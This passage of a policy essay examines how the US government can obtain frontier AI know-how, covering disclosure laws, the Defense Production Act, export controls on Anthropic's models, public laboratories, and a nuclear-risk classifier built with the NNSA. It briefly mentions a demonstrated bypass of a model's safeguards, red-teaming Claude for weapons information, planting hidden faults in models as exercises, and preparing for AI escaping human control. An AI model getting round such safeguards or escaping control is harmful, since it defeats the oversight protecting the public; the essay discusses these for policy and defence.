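American states mostly rely on written disclosures from companies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and send that office summaries of the risks they see in using their own models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Internal logs written for engineers would probably be more revealing than documents written for officials, but officials usually need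 a subpoena to see them, as California's attorney general did after the Hugging Face attack.

SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. This may turn out to be its most useful provision, because an engineer can explain which records matter and where a company keeps them. But officials cannot rely on whistleblowers, because employees decide whether and when to come forward.

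### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before other customers' orders. It also lets the federal government compel companies to provide information. Congress has to renew most of these powers every few years.

President Biden relied on the Act in October 2023 for an executive order on AI safety. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, companies had to notify the government of frontier training runs, describe how they protected their weights, report large data centres and share their safety test results. These requirements would have given officials many more documents than Executive Order 14409 does. Critics said that Biden had stretched a law meant to secure supplies, but Mark and Scher note that nobody had challenged the order in court by the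 time President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to obtain a model rather than information about one. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research organisation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials said they might declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or invoke the Act and use the software anyway, if the company held out.

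The best argument for Hegseth's position is that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how an army fights. Sitaraman and Pascal made a similar point in 2024 when they warned that a contractor might withhold something critical over a political difference. Lockwood, in *A critique of the call for public AI*, asked when a major technology company had ever done that and could not picture a successful one doing it, but Anthropic's refusal came close. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Congress had not passed the Act as a tool "to extort American companies", in a statement quoted by Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). She warned that using it this way would destroy its bipartisan support.

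The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that whether the threat was lawful depended on exactly what the Pentagon wanted. A demand for priority access to a model that Anthropic already sold would have been close to an ordinary use of the Act. A demand to drop restrictions from the contract is harder to classify. If the Pentagon had wanted a model retrained to behave differently, Anthropic's engineers would have had to build it, and the Act gives nobody the power to stop them from resigning.

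The Pentagon carried out its other threat and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation the company was still fighting in court in June. The designation could punish Anthropic for refusing, but it gave the government no information about the company's technology.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

The government used a different law four months later. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed an order promising voluntary cooperation, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

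The department based the order on export controls, the rules that restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. It had never treated access to an AI model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites three of the department's opinions, from 2009 to 2014, which the industry had taken to mean that the rules did not cover remote use of cloud software. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

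The government could therefore stop a frontier model in an afternoon, but it was much less clear that it understood the model. Officials acted after another company, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said the method had exposed a handful of minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could find too. The government published neither the order nor its evidence, so outsiders could not settle the question. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) objected that such private, one-off orders leave the public uninformed about the threat.

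The episode also makes the voluntary framework look less voluntary. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners that June after the government asked it to. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product for nearly three weeks has a strong reason to agree to such requests. This pressure probably gets officials more access than the text of Executive Order 14409 suggests, but it may also make companies more careful about what they write down.

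### Could AI research be born secret?

Some people want to treat AI research as the Atomic Energy Act treated bomb designs, as secret from the moment it exists. If Congress copied the 1946 version, inventors would also have to report their discoveries to the government. That requirement would be the most complete form of compelled disclosure, and the secrecy would slow the spread of new methods to other countries. Even imperfect secrecy can still be worthwhile when the lead it protects is only a few months long.

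Mark and Scher think that classification could be sound policy, but they see serious legal obstacles. No existing law gives an agency the power to impose it. The Supreme Court now expects Congress to speak clearly before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance, and this is surely such a question. They don't think the Defense Production Act would be enough, because Congress wrote it to increase supplies, not to restrict information.

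A new law would still have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and a federal district court agreed that such code was speech. Mark and Scher infer that the Constitution probably protects training algorithms too, since people write, read and discuss them. It probably does not protect model weights, which are instructions to a machine that nobody can read as an argument.

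A ban on publishing protected research would be a prior restraint, meaning that the government stops speech before it occurs. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because it could not show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A judge did restrain *The Progressive* over its hydrogen bomb article in 1979, but he could cite the known destructive power of hydrogen bombs. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The attack on Hugging Face has since provided some evidence of harm, but the company could repair that harm, and the attack would not show that publishing a particular training method was dangerous.

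Licensing the release of models would be easier to defend in court. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept it if the rules set clear standards and prompt deadlines, allowed appeals, and made the government justify each refusal. It is therefore legally easier for a government to control weights and access, which it can define and inspect, than to control ideas.

Even a lawful classification scheme would have trouble working. The government's monopoly on fissile material supported nuclear secrecy, but no single state has comparable control over anything AI depends on. Many of the people who would have to keep the secrets are foreign citizens. Rozenshtein warned that even export controls limited to model weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and that over time they would make it hard for American companies to recruit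 abroad. Requiring security clearances would have the same effects on a larger scale. Classification would also restrict what experts could share without giving the state their skills, as with SILEX, the laser enrichment process.

### Taking over a company

Nationalisation seems to solve this, because the state would get the files, the weights and the staff together. Supporters make a serious case that decisions about very powerful AI should belong to people voters can remove, and that a government can protect weights from foreign spies better than a company can. Belfield makes a version of this argument for a joint project between the United States, its allies and the companies, which he thinks could be safer and more legitimate than leaving the largest training runs to big technology firms or one state acting alone. It would also put those runs in a few well-guarded places.

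His case assumes that AI progress will keep depending on huge amounts of compute, so that only a few giants can compete. He acknowledges that significant algorithmic improvements would make the plan much less attractive. Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations suggests this has partly happened.

An American president could not seize an AI company without an act of Congress. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no authority to take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War. The Constitution would also require the government to compensate the owners fairly, and investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at hundreds of billions of dollars each in early 2026. The government would get relatively little hardware for that price, since both companies rent most of theirs.

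A government that bought an AI company might not keep its staff. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and the board took him back within days, although it had full legal control of the company and its files throughout. A government that bought OpenAI would have the same control, but employees could still leave for other employers, including some abroad.

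In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis described an alternative they called "soft nationalization", in which the government leaves the shares with investors and gradually takes control through security rules, contracts, reporting duties and powers over release. This costs far less, needs no major vote in Congress, and gives staff less reason to leave. American policy in the summer of 2026 resembled it, though nobody seems to have planned it.

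A weakness of soft nationalisation is that a government can gain control much faster than understanding. Officials may then use their power badly, or use it against companies they dislike. Days before the June order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models after a third-party assessment. But he also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", according to Rozenshtein. An assessor with real expertise therefore protects the companies as much as it protects the public.

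### What a Manhattan-scale project would cost

A government that cannot take over a company's knowledge could, with enough money, try to recreate it. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, July 2025), written for Epoch AI, considers how large such an effort might be. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in the 2025 economy. The Apollo programme peaked at 0.8 percent, or $244 billion.

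They then estimated how much training the larger sum would buy. They assumed spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware whose performance per dollar improves by 30 percent a year. If the project ran all its chips for 100 days at 40 percent of their peak speed, it could train a model with about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. A second estimate, based on the chips American companies seemed likely to own anyway, was about 3 × 10^29. Their main estimate, 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, was 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and put the project about two years ahead of the trend.

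Private spending has since overtaken these budgets. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, about six times the Manhattan figure of $122 billion and three times the Apollo figure. The comparison is rough because not all of this money pays for AI and some of it pays for data centres abroad. Still, a government that matched the Manhattan Project's peak spending would now be a medium-sized buyer of AI chips.

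A national project could pool the companies' compute, an advantage that money alone does not bring. Berg and Ho assumed that the government would do this, and estimated that it could multiply the compute available to the largest single project by four or five. Their final cluster had the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, about 26 times what Stargate Abilene had in November 2026. But the companies use much of their compute to serve customers, so pooling it would take services away from people who pay for them. If the government bought its own chips instead, it would raise the price of chips for everyone.

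The estimate also leaves out most of the difficulty of using so many chips. Berg and Ho point out that developers have to work up to a very large run through smaller experiments, which take time and cannot all happen at once. They suggest that this may be part of why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI more time and much more human effort than it expected. A government that bought the chips for such a run might still have no staff who had done one before.

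A less ambitious project would be much cheaper. Mira Murati's company released a large open-weight model about a year and a half after it was founded. A public laboratory with a similar team might do the same on a machine like Solstice, though its model would be some months behind the best. It is unclear whether a government could hire such a team.

### Why money alone does not bring in staff

Sitaraman and Pascal expected a public AI programme to attract "more affordable mission-driven staff". Lockwood, who worked in government supercomputing before moving to the AI infrastructure business, thought this absurd and considered recruitment the proposal's biggest problem. An ordinary taxpayer would not call people who know how to build frontier AI affordable. If the government trained its own experts, they would leave for higher pay at companies. He thought the government would keep losing people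 until it offered not only competitive pay but also a clear and compelling mission and a workplace that supports its best performers.

CAISSI's experience that year supports his view. The government fired a director within days, which higher salaries would not have prevented, and researchers whose reports go unpublished have less reason to stay. The British institute is evidence against his view, because it attracted senior people from AI companies. But they came to test models and study safety, and they might have been less willing to help a government department build a rival to their former employers.

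Lockwood's objection also applies more strongly to a government department than to a national laboratory. He praises the Department of Energy's use of outside contractors at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and says Sitaraman and Pascal ignored it. A contractor can set salaries outside the civil service scale and protect researchers from some political interference, but it would still have to compete for engineers with companies that pay their best ones in shares.

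A government with the right laws can compel companies to hand over almost anything that exists as a file, including training logs, incident reports, test results and, in principle, model weights. It can also compel access to a model and require engineers to answer questions under oath. The third premise is therefore mostly false for documents and models, although American officials in 2026 did not yet have most of these powers.

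A government can obtain the skill of training large models only by recruiting people who choose to work for it. No law can make engineers use their judgment on the government's behalf, and an investigator who questions them still has to know what to ask. Because the skill goes out of date, a public laboratory would need to keep recruiting from the companies and accept that many recruits will go back.

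## What a public laboratory can do without leading the field

A laboratory whose best recruits keep returning to the companies will probably never train the world's best model. The argument's fourth premise is the broader claim that a public laboratory cannot do the work people expect of it without the companies' decisive knowledge. But people expect at least six kinds of work, and most don't involve training a frontier model.

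In the table below, "frontier knowledge" means the unpublished methods and practical skill used to train a leading model, and "access" means use of a leading model that a company has trained.

| Function | Frontier knowledge | Access to a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models | Needed | Not enough by itself |
| Testing companies' models | Some, to interpret results | Needed |
| Supplying secret or rare scientific knowledge | Not needed | Needed only to build tools with it |
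| Research that companies neglect | Rarely needed | Needed for some of it |
| Hosting shared computing | Not needed | Not needed |
| Advising in an emergency | Some | Needed at short notice |

Public laboratories plainly do not lead the field in training AI models. Los Alamos National Laboratory's fact sheet *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* does propose building "frontier-class AI models", but these are models for defence and research that would learn from the laboratory's own experimental data. *Super Intelligence*, on the laboratory's website, describes the planned models as "domain-specific" and adds that dealing with frontier AI "will depend on close partnerships with the private sector".

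A public laboratory can also host shared computing without leading the field. Users can bring their own models. The laboratory has to keep a large machine running and decide who gets time on it, which the national laboratories have done for decades.

Companies neglect research that neither improves a product nor protects their reputation. Few would pay to enlarge a public database of RNA structures, or to repeat a competitor's failed safety experiment and publish the result. Open-weight models are good enough for much of this work. Sitaraman and Pascal wanted public-sector AI safety researchers to have frontier models of their own, and for some questions they are right, because a scientist studying how training produces unwanted behavior has to control the training. A smaller model may be enough for that, but the findings may not apply to a larger one.

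Testers need to use the model and know enough about training to guess where the model might fail and which records to request. Britain's AI Security Institute does such testing without training frontier models itself.

An emergency requires similar skills at a few hours' notice. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, officials would want advice from people who can read the agents' transcripts and have no stake in the answer. Laboratory scientists gave the government this sort of help during the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, although they were not drillers. For AI, the laboratory would need cleared staff who already knew the company's systems, and an access agreement signed beforehand, because there would be no time to negotiate one during a crisis.

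### Weapons data and OpenAI's models

The best thing a national laboratory can offer an AI company is knowledge the company cannot get elsewhere. Los Alamos holds records of nuclear weapons tests. The United States stopped testing in the early 1990s, so there will be no new test records unless testing resumes. Much of this information is Restricted Data, so a company cannot simply license it for a commercial model.

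Los Alamos wants to use these records to speed up the design, testing and production of weapons. In its fact sheet, the lab asks for "sustained investment" and lists a government affairs adviser's phone number, so its claims about the data are partly a pitch for funding. Outsiders can't check how much old test records improve a model, because the results would be secret too.

*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, an essay from the Washington research institute CSIS, identifies two assets that AI companies want because they are running short of good training text. One is decades of archived scientific data, much of it still in raw form. The other is the ability to produce new data by simulating nuclear reactions, ageing materials and weapons effects on the laboratories' supercomputers. The essay treats simulation output as new measurements, but a simulation reproduces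 any mistake in its program. The weapons designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed trusted their programs only as far as test results supported them, which suggests that real test data is the scarcer asset.

The most important exchange in the other direction began in January 2025, when Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's o-series models, then the company's newest reasoning models, on Venado. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before answering. The laboratory said it would also move Venado to a classified network and share it with Livermore and Sandia. According to CSIS, Los Alamos now runs OpenAI's models there.

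Customers usually send their questions to an AI company's computers. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, OpenAI's model runs on the laboratory's own computer, so weapons scientists can use it on secret work without sending that work to OpenAI. The two organisations had already worked together on AI safety and on measuring the reasoning of o1, an earlier model in the series. Los Alamos counted hundreds of uses of OpenAI's models across the national laboratories, including the design of materials and quantum algorithms.

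The laboratory announced that it would use the models, but it announced no right to study the weights, retrain the models or receive newer ones. The o-series is old by the standards of late 2026, and a closed network gets a better model only when someone installs one. Having an older model hardly matters for most scientific work, but it matters more when a laboratory wants to know what the newest models could do for an enemy.

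### The nuclear classifier

Officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the government's warhead agency, wanted to know whether Anthropic's Claude models would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Neither the agency nor Anthropic could find out alone. In April 2024 the agency's specialists began trying to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in such an environment before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

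After a year of these tests the two sides began to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic described the method in August 2025. The agency first wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons rather than nuclear power, medicine or policy, and kept the list's classification level low enough for Anthropic's staff to see it. The staff turned the list into a classifier. They took example prompts from the agency, generated hundreds more like them, and ran them all through the classifier. The agency checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

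The agency knew which questions come close to a weapon design but could not explain all its reasons. Anthropic had the engineers and the real conversations, but it could not share those conversations because it had promised its users privacy. They compared their judgments on invented prompts instead, so neither had to reveal confidential information. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

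In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Since every mistake was a dangerous prompt it missed, these figures imply that about 73 percent of the 300 prompts were dangerous and about 80 were harmless. The perfect score on harmless prompts is weaker evidence than it seems, because a classifier that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless conversations would still have a 9 percent chance of passing all 80.

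False alarms matter a great deal because dangerous questions are rare in real use. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects are dangerous. A classifier that caught nine or ten of them but had a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of its real traffic, it flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts and did not know it was running.

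Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, calls the project "security theater". She argues that a model's knowledge is limited to its training data, so if Claude's contained no nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. The Nth Country Experiment is evidence against her, since Dobson and Selden produced a credible design from public sources, and a model can be trained on far more of those than two physicists could read. But they had no plutonium, and obtaining it is the larger obstacle, which a classifier does not affect. Outsiders also can't tell how much Claude would have revealed without the classifier, because the agency's findings are secret.

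Even if the classifier prevents very little, it is good evidence about the fourth premise. The agency contributed something Anthropic could not have bought or worked out lawfully, and it needed access to Claude to do this but did not need to know how to train it.

### The Genesis Mission's first year

The Genesis Mission has extended this kind of exchange to much of American science. Clare Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026) says the mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade. In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million in grants and received more than 5,000 proposals. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, said this was about two and a half times the department's next largest response, in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Other agencies have since joined, and in July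 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) counted more than 15 of them.

By October the Genesis Mission had 297 projects, and the Department of Energy had just given 12 of the more advanced ones $159 million, an average of about $13 million each (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). A private company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, is building a computer model of its experimental fusion device. The University of California San Diego is making the database of known RNA structures five times larger so that AI models can learn from it. Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, is designing chips that survive radiation and extreme cold, while Lawrence Berkeley leads work on particle accelerators that run themselves. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis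 Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reports that the two laboratories lead 13 projects between them, on subjects including fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

These teams need good models, good data and somebody who understands RNA or accelerators, but they don't need to know how to train the successor to Claude or GPT-6.

Companies supply much of the AI. In July the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners in the Genesis Mission Consortium, which it had set up in February to work with outside organisations. In October, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The other eight, including Anthropic and Google, pledged the remaining $700 million.

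Most of the pledged support is unlikely to be cash. A compute credit is usually worth its face value only to someone who wants that company's services, and it costs the company less than face value to provide. Still, the pledges are about eight times the size of the March grant programme, and a university with 50 GPUs would welcome a small share.

The companies get several things in return, beginning with a place in the research. For the March grants, the department required large teams to apply with a private partner and encouraged small teams to find one. As a result, companies were the largest group in the first 278 awards, ahead of universities, national laboratories and nonprofits, Wilkinson reported. IBM promised up to $50 million in access to its quantum computers over five years, and the department chose it to lead a project, according to GovConWire. There is no evidence that the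 promise won IBM the project, but an official who has to decide on both the offer and the award is in an awkward position.

The companies may also get data. *White House Orders AI for Science*, a newsletter article about the original order, described the mission as a plan to share American data and resources with the leading AI companies. Thousands of scientists will also get used to particular products. If they use those products on the companies' own computers, the companies may learn where their models fail at difficult research, and competitors cannot easily copy that kind of usage data.

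Figures from the first year cover money and awards but not scientific productivity, which such young projects are unlikely to have changed yet. Gil told Axios that the mission needs more research funding from Congress and a law that makes it permanent. He disputes reports that his office was diverting other research money to Genesis. If the reports are right, the mission may be crowding out some of the neglected research that a public laboratory is supposed to do.

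### What the Los Alamos authors asked for

Thirteen days before the president launched the mission, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos gave a much gloomier account of the laboratories' position in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. Jason Pruet, who had earlier wanted to renew the government's postwar bargain with universities, was by then a guest scientist at the laboratory.

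One argument is that defence planning depends on both how long it takes to build weapons and how quickly science gives an enemy new options. A submarine that the navy designs today may serve until late in the century. AI has sped up only the science. Between 1994 and 2016, for example, the accuracy of predictions for the hardest protein structures rose from about 14 to 32 percent. At that rate, it would not have reached the level that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold system has already achieved until the 2070s.

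Their second argument is about the cost of producing ideas. Suppose six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, produce one promising new way to break a code in a year. The authors put the cost at perhaps a million dollars, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate methods for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each attempt costs 30 cents. The agents would therefore be worth trying even if each attempt were three million times less likely to succeed than the mathematicians' idea.

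This works only if checking an answer is also easy, as it is for a code-breaking method, which either recovers the message or doesn't. The paper puts shaped explosive charges in the same category, which seems optimistic, because Los Alamos spent much of the Second World War finding that explosives that worked in theory cracked in the mould.

Generous and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer might discover about weapons, and that the only way to find out is to try. They concede that neither the national laboratories nor the rest of the defence establishment has "the scale of effort" needed "to avoid strategic surprise". They add that for most of the previous 80 years, the United States was often first to make the disruptive breakthroughs. To show the difference in scale, they cite a $100 billion computer that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing.

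Their main remedy is an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a large computing facility where agents would look for new threats and defences. Officials could also use it to test what a powerful new model makes possible before it is widely available. They want a separate organisation inside the laboratories, protected from the usual procedures, to try out new ways of working. They ask the laboratories to explain the threat better, admitting that they have "so far not been effective" at this. To prepare for an AI system that escapes human control, they recommend an isolated machine for studying such systems and teams equipped in advance.

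They are employees and guests of a laboratory that would receive the money, so they have an interest in the answer. They also offer no evidence for their guess that adversaries are, or soon will be, using AI to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of military breakthroughs a week. But the admission is unflattering to the laboratory, which makes it more believable.

The proposed Los Alamos factory would run agents "built on frontier reasoning models", and the proposal calls for closer partnerships with AI companies to get those models into defence work. It attributes the current shortage to a lack of computers and to slow policy and procurement. On this account, Los Alamos could do most of what it wants with access to frontier models and much more compute, without learning to train such a model itself.

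### Absorptive capacity

A laboratory that always uses other people's models may eventually be unable to judge how good they are. The theory behind this worry comes from *Absorptive Capacity*, a 1990 paper by Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal about why companies pay for research when they could use other people's. They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. This ability depends mostly on what the firm's staff already know, much of which they learn by doing related research. A research budget therefore pays both for discoveries and for staff who can understand discoveries made elsewhere.

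Cohen and Levinthal tested the idea on about 1,700 business units of American manufacturers. If research also helps a firm learn, firms should do more of it where outside knowledge is harder to use. They found that firms tended to spend more on research where the relevant knowledge came from basic science, which is rarely tailored to a particular product. The evidence is indirect because the study measured firms' spending rather than their understanding, and a manufacturer in the 1970s had different problems from a safety tester. But the mechanism seems likely to apply to anyone who has to follow a technical field from outside.

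Their most worrying point is that a firm that gives up research early in a fast-moving field may not recognise later developments as important, and so may never see a reason to start again. A public laboratory could lose its judgment in this way without noticing, much as the weapons designers grew overconfident during the testing pause that began in 1958.

The objection is serious for testing and emergency advice, which depend on judgment, but it matters little for hosting computers or supplying nuclear data. Even for testing, a laboratory can meet the objection without leading the field. Cohen and Levinthal thought that firms had to do related research, which is much easier. Venado could train a model on the scale of Kimi K2.5 in about 67 days. A laboratory could do such a run every year or two as an exercise, publish what went wrong, and treat the experience its staff gain as the main product.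 Between runs, the same people could retrain open-weight models and plant hidden faults in some of them for their colleagues to find.

This would keep a laboratory's skills months or a couple of years behind the companies', which is probably close enough for its staff to ask good questions. The staff would not learn about methods that no company has published. Cohen and Levinthal wrote about firms learning from knowledge they could obtain, but an AI company can keep its training logs private.

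Hiring from companies helps, as Britain has shown. But recruits' knowledge goes out of date too, and a very good engineer who joins in 2026 and spends five years only testing models may still be relying on 2026 judgment in 2031. This is a reason to have testers train some models of their own, even if those models are never competitive.

### Exchange or dependence

The record since 2025 supports two readings. The favourable one is that public laboratories and companies have different knowledge and both gain from exchanging it, as they did with the nuclear classifier. The other is that the laboratories are becoming customers of a few suppliers whose products the government also has to judge.

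In February 2026 the laboratories learned from a dispute unrelated to their research how little control they had over their supply of AI. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (Axios, 2026) reported that Claude was then available throughout Lawrence Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 people, and at Lawrence Berkeley. Agencies had six months to stop, and *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that the Department of Energy had begun to review every contract and use.

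Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Three weeks earlier, the president had made the agency's director responsible for deciding which models are powerful enough for the government to examine before release.

Officials then disagreed for months. In August a judge struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Curi's *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" on 2 September, and that a senior Pentagon official insisted the next day that the company was still a risk. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts, according to Defense News' *US appeals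 court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Two weeks later Anthropic was among the companies pledging support to the Genesis Mission, so the government was accepting its help with science while keeping it out of military work.

In February the government cut off Anthropic, whereas people who fear dependence usually imagine a company cutting off the government. A scientist at Livermore who had built a project around Claude was no better off for the difference. The government did have alternatives. Salem reported that shortly after the break, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to put his company's models on the Pentagon's classified network. Having several suppliers, and open-weight models as a reserve, makes losing one much less dangerous.

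Competition among suppliers helps less when the laboratory has to judge them. Los Alamos National Laboratory says it could evaluate the reliability, safety and security of AI for the country. It would be evaluating the makers of tools that its own scientists use every day. OpenAI's pledge to Genesis alone is worth 20 times the annual budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre. No published case shows a laboratory softening a finding to please a company, but a director who expects credits next year has a reason to avoid criticising the company that provides them. The companies also share some interests, such as light regulation, so a supplier's rivals will not always help to expose its faults.

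Closer ties also carry security risks. CSIS warns that if companies and weapons laboratories share computing systems, a spy seeking commercial AI secrets may appear to be after nuclear ones, and the government might retaliate more severely than the theft deserved. The laboratories' data may also be easier to steal from a partner with weaker defences. The essay recommends keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories, which would protect their best asset but limit what they can trade.

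The favourable reading fits the classifier best, because Anthropic had no other lawful source for what the agency knew. The Genesis Mission looks more like an ordinary supply arrangement with a large discount, and the proposed AI factory would depend on companies for its most important component. A laboratory can reduce that dependence by using several suppliers, keeping its testers separate from the teams that rely on company credits, and maintaining open-weight models that it can keep using despite any dispute.

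So far, AI companies have mostly pledged tools and credits, which the government could buy if it had to. Training logs, records of failed safety tests and the right to study model weights are much harder to buy, and would be more useful to a laboratory that has to judge these companies. The laboratories could ask for some of those records in exchange for scientific data that the companies want.

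## Precedents in which public programmes drew on private know-how

American officials have bargained for companies' know-how before, with very different results. Four questions help to compare those cases with AI. Who held the decisive knowledge at the start? Did the state gain access to it by buying, by licensing or by imposing secrecy? Could the state judge the companies' work for itself by the end? And did the companies depend on the state for their income? Income matters because a company that depends on government orders usually has to show its files when the government asks.

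In AI, companies hold the practical skill of running large training jobs and the only full records of their own tests and incidents. The American government mostly buys access to models or asks for it. It has no secrecy law for AI research, though it has used export licensing once, against Anthropic. It also has less ability than Britain, which has some, to check the companies' claims independently. The leading companies don't need the government's money. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, which a company that depended on military contracts could hardly have done.

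The nuclear contractors worked mostly in government-owned plants, with material that only the government could own. Missile engineers, drug companies and chip makers were more independent, so their dealings with the state are closer to the situation in AI.

### Ramo-Wooldridge and the Aerospace Corporation

In February 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann told the US Air Force that it would need a radical reorganisation to get an intercontinental missile in reasonable time. Convair, an aircraft company, was already developing one called Atlas. The committee wanted a new technical group with authority over the whole programme, including Convair's part, and thought senior officials might have to draft people for it from universities, companies and government. The U.S. Air Force's *Report of the Secretary of the Air Force Management Study Committee* (1960) says that neither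 industry nor the Air Force was then competent to manage such a project. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF’s Missile Program*, written ten years after the committee's advice, says much the same.

Many people understood engines or guidance, but few were skilled in systems engineering, which meant working out how all the parts of an untried weapon would fit together and which others had to change when one part changed. Von Neumann and his colleagues opposed giving this job to any aircraft company because they thought none had enough scientific expertise.

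The candidate was Ramo-Wooldridge, a young company founded by two former Hughes Aircraft scientists. At a meeting in July 1954, Donald Quarles, an assistant secretary of defense, set out two options. Ramo-Wooldridge could advise the Air Force with a small staff while the airframe company took responsibility for the missile, or it could direct the engineering itself and would then have to grow as large as the work required. In September the Air Force put Ramo-Wooldridge in charge of the engineering.

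The officers who recommended this thought that aircraft companies were too busy and would struggle to attract leading scientists. They also liked that Ramo-Wooldridge had no missile to sell. To keep it that way, the Air Force made the company ineligible to develop or produce the missile or any of its components.

The arrangement worked well technically. The Thor and Atlas missiles became operational quickly, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’* (1961) also describes how, with one organisation directing several projects, the engineers could try a part from another missile if one was failing. This would have been much harder for separate manufacturers working on one missile each.

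But Ramo-Wooldridge had received most of its money from Thompson Products, which sold missile components. The two companies merged in 1958 to form Thompson Ramo Wooldridge, or TRW, and the Air Force work went to a subsidiary called Space Technology Laboratories (STL), which was a company despite its name. STL helped the Air Force evaluate bids from manufacturers that competed with its parent. TRW put up internal barriers between STL and the rest of the company, but according to Astronautics Now, rivals still complained of an unfair advantage. TRW was unhappy too, because the rules limited the hardware contracts it could bid for.

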